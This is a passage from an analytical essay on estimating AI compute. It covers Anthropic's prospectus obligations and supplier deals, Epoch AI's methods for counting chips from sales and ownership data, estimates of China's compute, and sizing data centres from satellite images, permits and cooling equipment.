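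The step from $807 billion to $895.4 billion is harder to explain because the two totals cover different things. According to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*, Anthropic left $150–175 billion of possible payments out of its total because the arrangements had no fixed dollar commitment. These probably include the later TPU capacity and the AMD agreement. Without those two, and with Google's newer minimum, the deals in the table come to about $644 billion, which leaves about $250 billion of Anthropic's total unaccounted for. Much of this may be lease interest and long data centre leases that the prospectus does not describe individually. The gap is wider if Anthropic counted only the non-cancellable part of the SpaceX deal.

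Forlini dates the $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, but most of it seems likely to come from contracts signed after that date. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments were only about $55 billion at the end of 2025, excluding equipment leases. They had reached $265.6 billion by the end of June 2026.

Anthropic's own total is the best of the seven for measuring what it owes, but a poor guide to computing power in any given year. Only $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. About $381 billion more is due by the end of 2030, and about $449 billion, half the total, between 2031 and 2045. The spending covers infrastructure as well as chips. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) mentions a reported $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, although Reuters could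 not verify it.

### Blanks, redactions and missing gigawatts

Blanks in a draft prospectus are usually filled in later. National Law Review compared the versions of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the table of contractual obligations stayed empty through five confidential amendments and the first public version. The November amendment filled in the table and added third-quarter results.

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to its October filing, including several of its financing agreements and a chip lease. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blacked out the price of each "pod" of chips, the units of capacity that trigger some of Amazon's funding, and the revenue targets that govern some of Google's. SEC rules let a company withhold such details if it treats them as private and they are not material to investors.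 Anyone estimating compute would need the price per pod to convert the $161.2 billion of rent into a number of chips.

The prospectus also gives no capacity in gigawatts. Announcements and press reports do, but combining their gigawatts with the prospectus's dollars can be misleading. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* describes two deals of five gigawatts each. The Google deal is reportedly worth $200 billion over five years, and the Amazon deal $100 billion over ten. Dividing the money by the capacity and the years gives $8 billion per gigawatt-year for Google and $2 billion for Amazon. Amazon's chips may well be cheaper, but a fourfold difference is implausible.

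A more likely reason is that the figures describe different things. Amazon's five gigawatts is an "up to" figure that may not be reached for years, while its dollar figure appears to be close to the minimum that Anthropic later disclosed. At $2 per H100e-hour, the rental price assumed earlier, a gigawatt of IT power would cost around $17 billion a year, so Amazon's $11 billion a year would rent well under one gigawatt on average. This estimate is rough because the actual price is unknown, but it shows that a minimum payment can support far less capacity than the five gigawatts in the headline.

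Early press reports of the dollar amounts were not very reliable either. Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (May 2026) reported $200 billion for Google, $100 billion for Amazon and $63 billion for Broadcom by 2027. Amazon's figure turned out to be within 10% of the disclosed minimum. Google's was far above its minimum, perhaps because it included some of the TPU capacity that Anthropic later listed as an estimate. Broadcom's was well under half the rent in the prospectus, but that rent covers more years.

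### The other company's filing

A company selling compute may have to disclose more about a deal than the AI company buying it. SpaceX filed its prospectus in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's became public. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June 2026 while capacity increased. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

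Before SpaceX's prospectus, outsiders had little more than a capacity figure. Verdict's *Anthropic secures SpaceX deal* reports that Anthropic had arranged to use more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 and later extended the deal to a second site, Colossus II. The prospectus confirmed that Anthropic was the customer and that the deal covered both sites. It also disclosed the price and the exit right, but not the number of chips.

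At $1.25 billion a month, three years would cost just under $45 billion. Reuters reported a maximum of $84.5 billion in September, and the October prospectus gave $120.5 billion. The figures are consistent because Anthropic signed a series of deals with SpaceX between May and October. Anyone checking one company's claim against the other's filing has to compare figures from the same date. In this case the 90-day exit right is a better check than the total, since both companies described it the same way.

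Other suppliers' filings vary in usefulness. TeraWulf, a small data centre company, recorded a twenty-year lease of roughly 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky, due for delivery in 2027 and 2028. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, cites this lease as one of several Anthropic deals visible in a supplier's filing. The cloud company CoreWeave announced a multi-year deal in a press release, but the deal, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, appears in none of its SEC filings. Companies have to disclose what is material to their own investors, so a contract large enough to transform TeraWulf might not be listed separately in Amazon's filings.

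### Backlogs and double counting

For the largest cloud companies, the most useful public number is often remaining performance obligations, the revenue a company expects from signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered. Journalists usually call this the backlog. AWS reported a backlog of about $578 billion at the end of September 2026, and Sean calculates that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of it. In spring 2026, The Decoder relayed an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic together accounted for about half of a combined $2 trillion backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle.

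A backlog can show that a supplier has a large contract, and a sudden jump can help date it. But it rarely shows who the customer is, and it covers every kind of cloud service. Under American accounting rules, it also generally excludes revenue from any period the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so most of the SpaceX deal would probably not count, even if Anthropic went on using the capacity until 2029. The backlog can therefore understate the computing power a supplier will provide.

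The same term can also refer to payments to an AI developer rather than from it. Anthropic's own remaining performance obligations were about $10.8 billion in June 2026, according to Kahn. This is the amount Anthropic's customers have agreed to buy from it, not what it owes its suppliers.

Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon and Amazon's backlog from Anthropic describe the same purchase, so adding them together would count it twice. Double counting is harder to avoid when several companies announce parts of one project. In November 2025 Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft and to contract for an additional gigawatt. *Novi moćan AI savez*, tportal's report on the deal, also mentions a gigawatt of Nvidia systems for Anthropic. Since Microsoft's cloud runs on Nvidia chips, these could easily be the same gigawatt.

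Leasing adds more ways to count the same equipment more than once. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* explains that on 26 October 2026 several banks and the investment firm Blackstone announced $63 billion of financing for a new company that will buy Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. One rack of chips could therefore appear as a sale by Broadcom, an asset of the new company and rent owed by Anthropic. To avoid counting it three times, an outsider has to trace the rack to where it will be installed and count it only there, but the contracts often don't give enough detail to do this.

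### When the supplier also provides the money

A large purchase is normally some evidence that the buyer expects to need the product and can pay for it. That evidence is weaker when the seller provides part of the money. Forlini lists potential financing for Anthropic of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total of $77 billion is about a fifth of what Anthropic owes the three companies under the leases and minimums in the table. Broadcom, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD and the chip manufacturer TSMC also bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares when it went public. The $26 billion is more than a third of what Anthropic must pay for purchases and leases in the following year.

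Anthropic can pay the rent on its leased chips by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. Rijo reports that Anthropic can use the notes only for this rent. They carry 9% annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt rather than collecting every quarter. If Anthropic fails to meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price.

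Broadcom has also promised to cover part of any loss to the lenders behind the $63 billion leasing company. If Anthropic stops paying and the lenders sell the equipment, Broadcom will make up the difference between the sale price and 72.5% of the outstanding amount. For example, if $40 billion is outstanding, the lenders are guaranteed $29 billion. If the equipment then sells for $20 billion, Broadcom pays $9 billion and the lenders lose the remaining $11 billion. Broadcom could owe up to about $43 billion under the guarantee. A ratings analyst quoted by UA.News considers TPUs harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers are set up to use them.

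Critics call such arrangements circular because the same companies invest in Anthropic and receive money back from it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the three cloud companies, which resell its models. Investors therefore have reason to be careful about treating Anthropic's purchases as independent proof of demand.

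The criticism matters less for estimating how many chips will exist. A chip that Broadcom finances provides the same compute as one that Anthropic buys with cash. The supplier also has a lot to lose if the project fails, and some of the financing depends on physical progress. Amazon will release its $15 billion in blocks of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches set levels of computing capacity. If either company disclosed a release, outsiders would know that Anthropic had reached the required level, but not what that level was, because the figure is redacted.

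Anthropic also did not need this help immediately. At the end of September 2026 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Its only debt was $6.2 billion of convertible notes issued to Amazon, which suggests that it had not yet paid any rent with Broadcom's notes. The danger is mostly in later years. If Anthropic's revenue fell short of expectations, the Broadcom notes could become more expensive just as it struggled to meet the minimums, and several suppliers would lose money on both their contracts and their shares. Adding up the commitments as though each were a separate forecast would hide their shared dependence on Anthropic's revenue.

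### OpenAI without a prospectus

OpenAI has put off its share listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and has no public prospectus. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, statements by its executives and filings by its suppliers.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $45 billion on servers in 2026, up from $17 billion in 2024, and plans to spend about $180 billion in 2029. These projections assume very rapid revenue growth. OpenAI's public totals have also changed. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was giving investors a figure of about $600 billion by 2030. The second figure covers fewer years, so OpenAI may have cut its plans by less than the two numbers suggest. Without a table of obligations like Anthropic's,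 it is hard to tell how much of either figure was under contract.

A letter of intent can commit companies to very little, as OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia shows. In September 2025 the two companies announced one for at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the systems came into use. Both figures were widely reported as a "deal". Two months later, Nvidia warned in its quarterly filing that it might never reach a definitive agreement, so anyone who read the filing could tell that neither figure was binding. In February 2026 Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round instead, and the following month its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion investment was probably not going to happen.

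Stargate, announced in January 2025, covers many sites and contracts. Its $500 billion total is planned spending that OpenAI expected to share with the investment company SoftBank, the cloud company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI itself must pay. OpenAI also has a contract with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion. The two totals overlap because Oracle supplies OpenAI with computing power at Stargate sites, including Abilene.

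Part of the Abilene campus was running by September 2025. Oracle and OpenAI had also discussed expanding it from about 1.2 gigawatts to about 2, but Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that they had dropped the expansion after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. OpenAI said it had chosen to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Anyone who had already counted the expansion in Abilene's total would have to subtract it and watch for the same capacity to be announced at another site.

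## Counting chips from sales and ownership records

A chip maker's accounts cover chips it has already delivered, while a compute contract covers chips that a supplier hopes to deliver, sometimes years from now. Nvidia books revenue when hardware reaches its immediate customer, so cancelled expansions, or two companies announcing the same gigawatt, don't inflate estimates based on its results. But it is hard to convert that revenue into a number of chips, because Nvidia reports revenue every quarter but unit sales only occasionally.

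Epoch AI maintains two datasets that rely on this approach. One estimates how many AI chips the main designers have sold, and the other estimates who owns them.

### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI begins with Nvidia's data centre revenue and keeps only the part that Nvidia labels "compute", which leaves out networking equipment. It takes off a few per cent for software and cloud services. It then splits the remainder among chip models, using what Nvidia has told investors about how each is selling, and divides by price:

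> chips of one model = hardware revenue × the model's share of it ÷ average price

In the quarter that ended in July 2025, for example, Nvidia's data centre revenue was about $41 billion. Compute made up about 84.5% of that revenue in the first nine months of the financial year. If the same share held for the quarter and 97% of compute revenue came from hardware, Nvidia had about $33.6 billion of chip revenue. It was then selling Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and newer Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). Epoch AI's notes on the product mix suggest that about 20% of revenue came from Hopper chips, with the rest split evenly between the two Blackwell models. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the table uses the same figure for the B300. The low and high prices are the ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

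| | Low prices | Middle prices | High prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 ($6.7 billion) | 305,000 at $22,000 | 262,000 at $25,600 | 224,000 at $30,000 |
| B200 ($13.4 billion) | 407,000 at $33,000 | 361,000 at $37,200 | 320,000 at $42,000 |
| B300 ($13.4 billion) | 354,000 at $38,000 | 311,000 at $43,200 | 274,000 at $49,000 |
| **Total chips** | 1.07 million | 935,000 | 818,000 |
| **Total H100e** | 2.21 million | 1.94 million | 1.71 million |

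Moving every price from one end of its range to the other changes the total by less than a third. The product mix matters less, since shifting ten percentage points of revenue between Hopper and Blackwell changes the total by about 4%.

The prices could all be wrong in the same direction, though. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, and an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38% more than its chips alone, according to one cost breakdown. If Nvidia sold more complete servers than analysts think, the same revenue would mean fewer chips of every model.

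Nvidia has given outsiders one good chance to check the method. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 6 million Blackwell processors outside China. He counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell chip separately, so the Blackwell figure was 3 million chips in the usual sense. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million Hoppers, about 7% too many, and 2.54 million Blackwells, about 15% too few. These errors partly cancel, so the model's total in H100e was about 7% too low.

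The Hopper figure is the less convincing of the two. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the sales data, its analysts fixed a bug that had made prices too high, found that their Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised their price assumptions slightly. Some of the agreement therefore comes from adjusting the model to match Nvidia's count.

For most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of the 90% range is roughly twice the bottom. That width seems about right for Nvidia, or perhaps wider than necessary, but estimates for other companies' chips have had larger errors.

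### Chips that never go on sale

Google and Amazon design AI chips for their own data centres and rent them out through the cloud. Neither company has historically sold the chips, so they can't be counted by dividing sales revenue by price. This leaves out a large share of AI chips. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of chip shipments, puts Google at 976,000 H100e and Amazon at 221,000 in the last quarter of 2025, compared with 2.96 million for Nvidia. Google and Amazon together make up about a quarter of the chart's total.

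For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI looks at the supplier's accounts instead. Google buys the chips from Broadcom, which reported about $20 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2025 financial year. Custom processors brought in roughly 65% of this, and Google accounted for perhaps 90% of those, or about $12 billion. There is no public price, so Epoch AI estimates what a chip costs to make and adds Broadcom's profit:

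> price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A TPUv7 that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at a 65% margin, the two ends of Epoch AI's range. A billion dollars would buy 100,000 chips at the lower price and 70,000 at the higher one.

The mix of TPU generations has been harder to estimate than the price. Google says little about the mix, so Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates, mainly by assuming that Google switched to new generations sooner. The revision raised the estimated number of TPUs by 5% and their estimated total computing power by 36%.

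Amazon's chips are even harder to count, because its suppliers disclose less in their accounts than Broadcom does. Epoch AI based its first estimate on two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, which it thought held about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. It scaled this up to 2.5 million using rough guesses about the campuses' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips. In February 2026 Amazon told investors that it had "landed" more than 1.4 million, so the estimate had been too high by a factor of about 1.8. Amazon's figure is also ambiguous, since "landed" could mean delivered or running.

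Errors like these will affect the world total more as in-house chips become more common. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a November 2026 estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100e and double the previous quarter's computing power.

### From chips to owners

Nvidia's regulatory filings reveal little about who ends up with its chips. They don't name its large customers, many of which are manufacturers that build the chips into servers for someone else. Nvidia's remarks to investors are more useful. For most of 2025, it attributed about half of its data centre revenue to large cloud companies, which Epoch AI takes to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. These four and Meta are the five American "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest data centre fleets.

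Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide Nvidia's data centre revenue among its customers, then checks the result against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of that revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's capital budget during an AI building boom. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised Meta's share to about 13%. It kept Microsoft at 21% and put Amazon and Google at about 9% each and Oracle at 7 to 8%.

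A share of revenue is slightly different from a share of chips because the biggest buyers get discounts. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and pay a fraction *d* less than everyone else, each dollar buys them more chips than the average price implies, by a factor of:

> (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With half the market and a discount of 5 to 10%, the factor is about 1.03 to 1.06.

The evidence is better for CoreWeave because it discloses more about its fleet. During 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts, or 1,472 watts per chip, close to the 1,450 watts that Epoch AI calculates from server specifications. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, which Epoch AI converted to a running fleet of about 781,000 H100 equivalents by the end of the year. At typical rental prices that fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, compared with CoreWeave's actual revenue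 of $5.1 billion.

Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that the five hyperscalers have more than 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google alone has about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the total. TPUs account for almost 4 million of those (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

Two companies' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company has more chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the overlap may come only from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold. If Nvidia sold more than expected, both companies probably have more, and the larger one is still larger.

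The least reliable category is "Other", which is what remains after Epoch AI subtracts the owners it can identify. In April 2026, it found that it had not been subtracting Oracle's Nvidia chips properly. According to the *Changelog* for the ownership data, the mistake had inflated both "Other" and the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%.

Owners are also becoming harder to identify. Epoch AI could count every TPU as Google's through 2025, but Broadcom has since begun supplying them for Anthropic, partly through the leasing company that Blackstone and several banks are financing.

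### The wait between sale and operation

Epoch AI's reference case assumes that chips start running one quarter after they are sold, which means 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then. That delay is roughly consistent with CoreWeave's experience. The company told investors in May 2025 that installation took around three months, although by the end of the year it was deploying some chips within weeks of getting access to a finished building. Other buyers may be slower. Nvidia also books revenue when a server manufacturer receives the chips, so part of the delay can pass before the final owner has them.

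A wait of three months leaves such a large gap because sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about 20% of all the computing power ever sold, and the latest two quarters for about 37%. These shares are close to the 20% and 40% gaps in Epoch AI's one-quarter and two-quarter cases.

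No more recent public estimate seems to compare chips sold with chips running. If growth and installation times have stayed about the same, roughly a fifth of the chips sold are not yet running, but that is now many more chips. A shortage of power or finished buildings would widen the gap.

Some errors go in the other direction. The count leaves out Nvidia's own stock of unsold and undelivered goods, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also does not subtract chips that have broken down or been retired. It expects this to matter little because most of the world's chips are new.

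### China

China is the hardest large country to count because only one of the four ways its companies get computing power, legal imports, leaves a reasonably good public record. The other three are buying Chinese chips, smuggling in chips that American export controls forbid, and renting chips in other countries. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates all four, and Epoch AI has published figures for three of them.

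| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk, H100e (90% range) | Epoch AI, H100e (90% range where given) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 (395,000–570,000) | About 400,000, Nvidia only |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 (560,000–1.1 million) | About 745,000, Huawei and Cambricon only |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million (600,000–1.8 million) | Not estimated |
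| **Total** | **2.8 million (1.8–4.8 million)** | **About 1.8 million without rented chips** |

Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's total is also about 1.8 million. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its figures for legal imports and Huawei chips largely from Epoch AI. In the other categories, ChinaTalk's higher count of Chinese chips happens to offset its lower count of smuggled ones.

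Legal imports are the most certain part of the count. The largest group is about 1.5 million H20s, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with the export controls. They add up to only 224,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), but the H20 has a lot of memory bandwidth, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for inference.

Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected 653,000 of Huawei's better chip, the Ascend 910C, and 152,000 of the older 910B. The brokerage Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the two projections come to about 550,000 and 390,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000 chips in total, possibly because it left out those made with foreign parts. Epoch AI favors SemiAnalysis's estimate because its work is more detailed.

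Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* also used a reported 200,000 Ascend 910Bs for 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated 400,000. The disagreement hardly affects the comparison with the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive and which matches Epoch AI's later estimate for that year. Even then, Huawei would have produced only about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia.

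### Counting smuggled chips

Smugglers don't publish sales records, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the flow of smuggled chips to China at two points. One estimate adds up the chips that indictments and press reports describe as leaving legitimate supply chains. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for almost 90% of the computing power. Epoch AI lowers this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It then raises the total to include undetected smuggling, assuming that the public cases represent 10 to 80% of the real flow. The result is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

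The other estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. It gives 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. It builds on work by the American think tank CNAS (2025), whose researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

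Epoch AI averages the two estimates, which narrows the range. This is reasonable only if their errors are largely independent. They may not be, because some cases appear in both estimates and both depend on what the same few journalists uncovered.

ChinaTalk's figure is lower mostly because it assumes a different mix of smuggled chips. The two chip counts are fairly close in Epoch AI's comparison, at 378,000 and 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which raises its total in H100e. Both estimates could also change quickly. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

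### Chips rented abroad, and some outside checks

ChinaTalk considers the rented chips the most uncertain part of its total. It estimated the size of known projects, such as a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and then added an allowance for projects that nobody has found. It asked the four major American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms, and none would answer.

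Renting can also lead to double counting. Epoch AI counts the Johor chips as Oracle's in its ownership data, and ChinaTalk includes them in China's total. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100e is about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide, but because of this overlap, it doesn't follow that the other 86% is available to everyone else or that China's share is additional to what American companies own.

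A companion article in ChinaTalk also arrived at roughly 2.8 million, by working backwards from the computing power needed to train and run China's models. The two writers compared their estimates only after finishing them. Even so, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude, which seems wise given how much each method depends on judgement.

Customs records offer a more independent check on where chips are. Epoch AI used them and data on domestic production to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. That is consistent with the figure of 1.8 million H100e inside China, which would be 9% of the world total at the end of 2025, although customs declarations presumably miss many smuggled chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compiled a list of known clusters, found 75% in the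 United States and 15% in China in early 2025.

A reader of ChinaTalk's article pointed to a Chinese government speech that reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOPS (thousand trillion operations per second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e, close to both estimates, if the figure counts 16-bit operations, but only 800,000 if it counts 8-bit operations.

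### A ceiling on capacity

A chip count is most useful as an upper limit. To set that limit, an outsider should count chips sold rather than chips running, and use the top of the range rather than the middle. For China, that gives 4.8 million H100e. For the world at the end of 2025, it gives at least 22 million. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million leaves out smaller chip designers, which may add as much as 10%, and the uncertainty in the sales estimates would raise the limit further.

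Such a limit is far too high to show whether a particular model crossed a legal threshold. At 40% utilisation, 4.8 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 90 days, roughly 300 times California's threshold. A limit based on the chips one company owns also leaves out any it rents, such as those Meta rents from Google and CoreWeave.

The limit works better as a test of very large claims. OpenAI's letter of intent with Nvidia was for at least ten gigawatts of systems. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI estimates for Abilene, ten gigawatts would power about 8.6 million H100e. Nvidia sold about 3 million in the last quarter of 2025, so the plan would have taken almost nine months of its entire output at that rate. Nvidia could have supplied that many over several years, but for OpenAI to have them all running within a year, most of Nvidia's other customers would have had to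 go without.

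## Measuring data centres from satellite images, permits and power equipment

Sales figures give an upper limit on the number of chips a company or country can have, but they don't show where the chips are. Data centres are easier to locate because they need land, a large power supply and cooling equipment, much of which stands outdoors. On 30 November 2026 Epoch AI's database of data centres covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It treats several buildings as one site if they share an operator or hardware owner and stand close together, usually within 10 kilometres.

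### Finding a site and recognising it

To find a data centre, Epoch AI's analysts usually start with company announcements, news reports, commercial databases and social media posts, which may narrow the location down only to a city or county. They then look through free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2, a European satellite, for freshly cleared land and very large buildings. After the New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they found the buildings in Madison County by comparing them with a known Amazon campus in Indiana. They also sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in an Ohio business park and came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

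Warehouses can also have large pale roofs, so analysts identify data centres by looking for a combination of cooling units, backup generators and a substation. Cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top, standing around the building or on its roof. Backup generators, usually diesel, are boxes in a row along one side. The substation connects the site to the electricity grid. In the United States it usually looks like a grey slab covered with boxes and cables.

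The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds ways to avoid misidentifying buildings and equipment. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse. Generators have no visible fans, unlike cooling units. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger than backup generators, and their exhaust stacks look like circles from above. These cues come mostly from American sites and can fail elsewhere. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, substations may be indoors because of the heat. The author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the fact that the two organisations agree on what to look for is not independent evidence.

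The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centres in satellite images without already knowing roughly where they are. This qualifies the earlier point that a secret gigawatt-scale site would be hard to sustain. Its cooling equipment would be visible in images of the site, but analysts would first need a reason to look there.

### What permits add

Companies building data centres need permits from local authorities, many of which publish the documents online. The air-quality permit is often the most useful because it lists the number and capacity of the site's backup diesel generators, which pollute the air. A permit for 60 generators of 2.5 megawatts each would suggest a site of about 150 megawatts. This estimate works only if the company has bought enough backup capacity to run the whole site at once. Epoch AI finds that some companies buy much less, increasingly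 at the largest sites, so estimates based on generators can be too low for the sites that matter most.

Applications may also include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings. They are therefore a better guide to a site's future than a photograph of bare earth, but they don't reliably show what a company has installed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI's permits for the first Colossus site in Memphis allowed 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs taken from an aeroplane had shown 35 by April 2025. After complaints from residents, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

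Observers can also estimate the capacity of power equipment by comparing its size with that of similar equipment whose capacity is known. The Memphis utility had said that one substation at Colossus would provide 150 megawatts. It had not given a capacity for a third substation, but the two looked about the same size, so an observer could guess that the third would provide a similar amount. The utility later gave figures of 142 megawatts for the substation it had originally put at 150, and 150 megawatts for the third.

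### From fans to megawatts

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses ends up as heat, and the cooling system has to remove it. The capacity of the cooling system therefore gives a rough measure of how much power the computers can use. Epoch AI built a statistical model from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. It estimates the capacity of each unit from the type of cooling, the number and diameter of the fans, and the floor space the unit takes up. Counting the fans on a unit takes images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. The conversion to power is then:

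> IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead
>
> total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators unless it has better evidence. Companies more often publish ordinary PUE, which compares total energy use with IT energy use over a period. That figure tends to be lower because cooling systems work hardest on hot days. Google's average PUE was 1.09 in 2025.

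Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the cooling model. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit put the flow of water through the towers at 144,480 gallons per minute, and under the industry's standard conversion every three gallons per minute can remove 4,396 watts of heat:

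> 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

The two results are less than 1% apart. However, the permit confirms only the cooling capacity, which can be very different from the power available to AI chips. At a peak PUE of 1.2, 210.5 megawatts of cooling would suggest roughly 175 to 210 megawatts of IT power for the building. Yet Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 237 megawatts in September 2026. Epoch AI's figure for May, when the third building was nearly finished, was 158 megawatts, so each building seems to account for about 79. Google may have installed spare towers, or the towers may also cool computers not used for AI.

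### The wrong kind of cooling

The model can give badly wrong results if an analyst misidentifies the cooling equipment. Cooling towers and dry systems can look similar from above. A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating some of its water, while a dry system keeps the water in sealed pipes and blows air past them, so it needs many more fans to remove the same heat. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has a closed water loop and 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*.

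Epoch AI first mistook the cooling equipment at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and its model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. The analysts realised that this was far too much for a building of that size and later learned that the units were air-cooled. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put the site's IT power at 369 megawatts in July 2026 and no longer lists the cooling model as evidence. A misidentification that made a site look only 50% too large would have been much easier to miss.

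Even when analysts identify the equipment type correctly, the real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, based on product specifications. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it could check the model against other evidence, such as a chip count, the estimates were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. These comparisons make the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted it using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates overall to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

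An estimate of 500 megawatts therefore means there is a four-in-five chance that the true figure is between about 360 and 700. This is accurate enough to tell a 100-megawatt site from a gigawatt one, but not to rank sites of similar size. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana first with 1,037 megawatts and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis second with 946, a gap well within the usual error. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and moved it to first place.

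### From megawatts to chips

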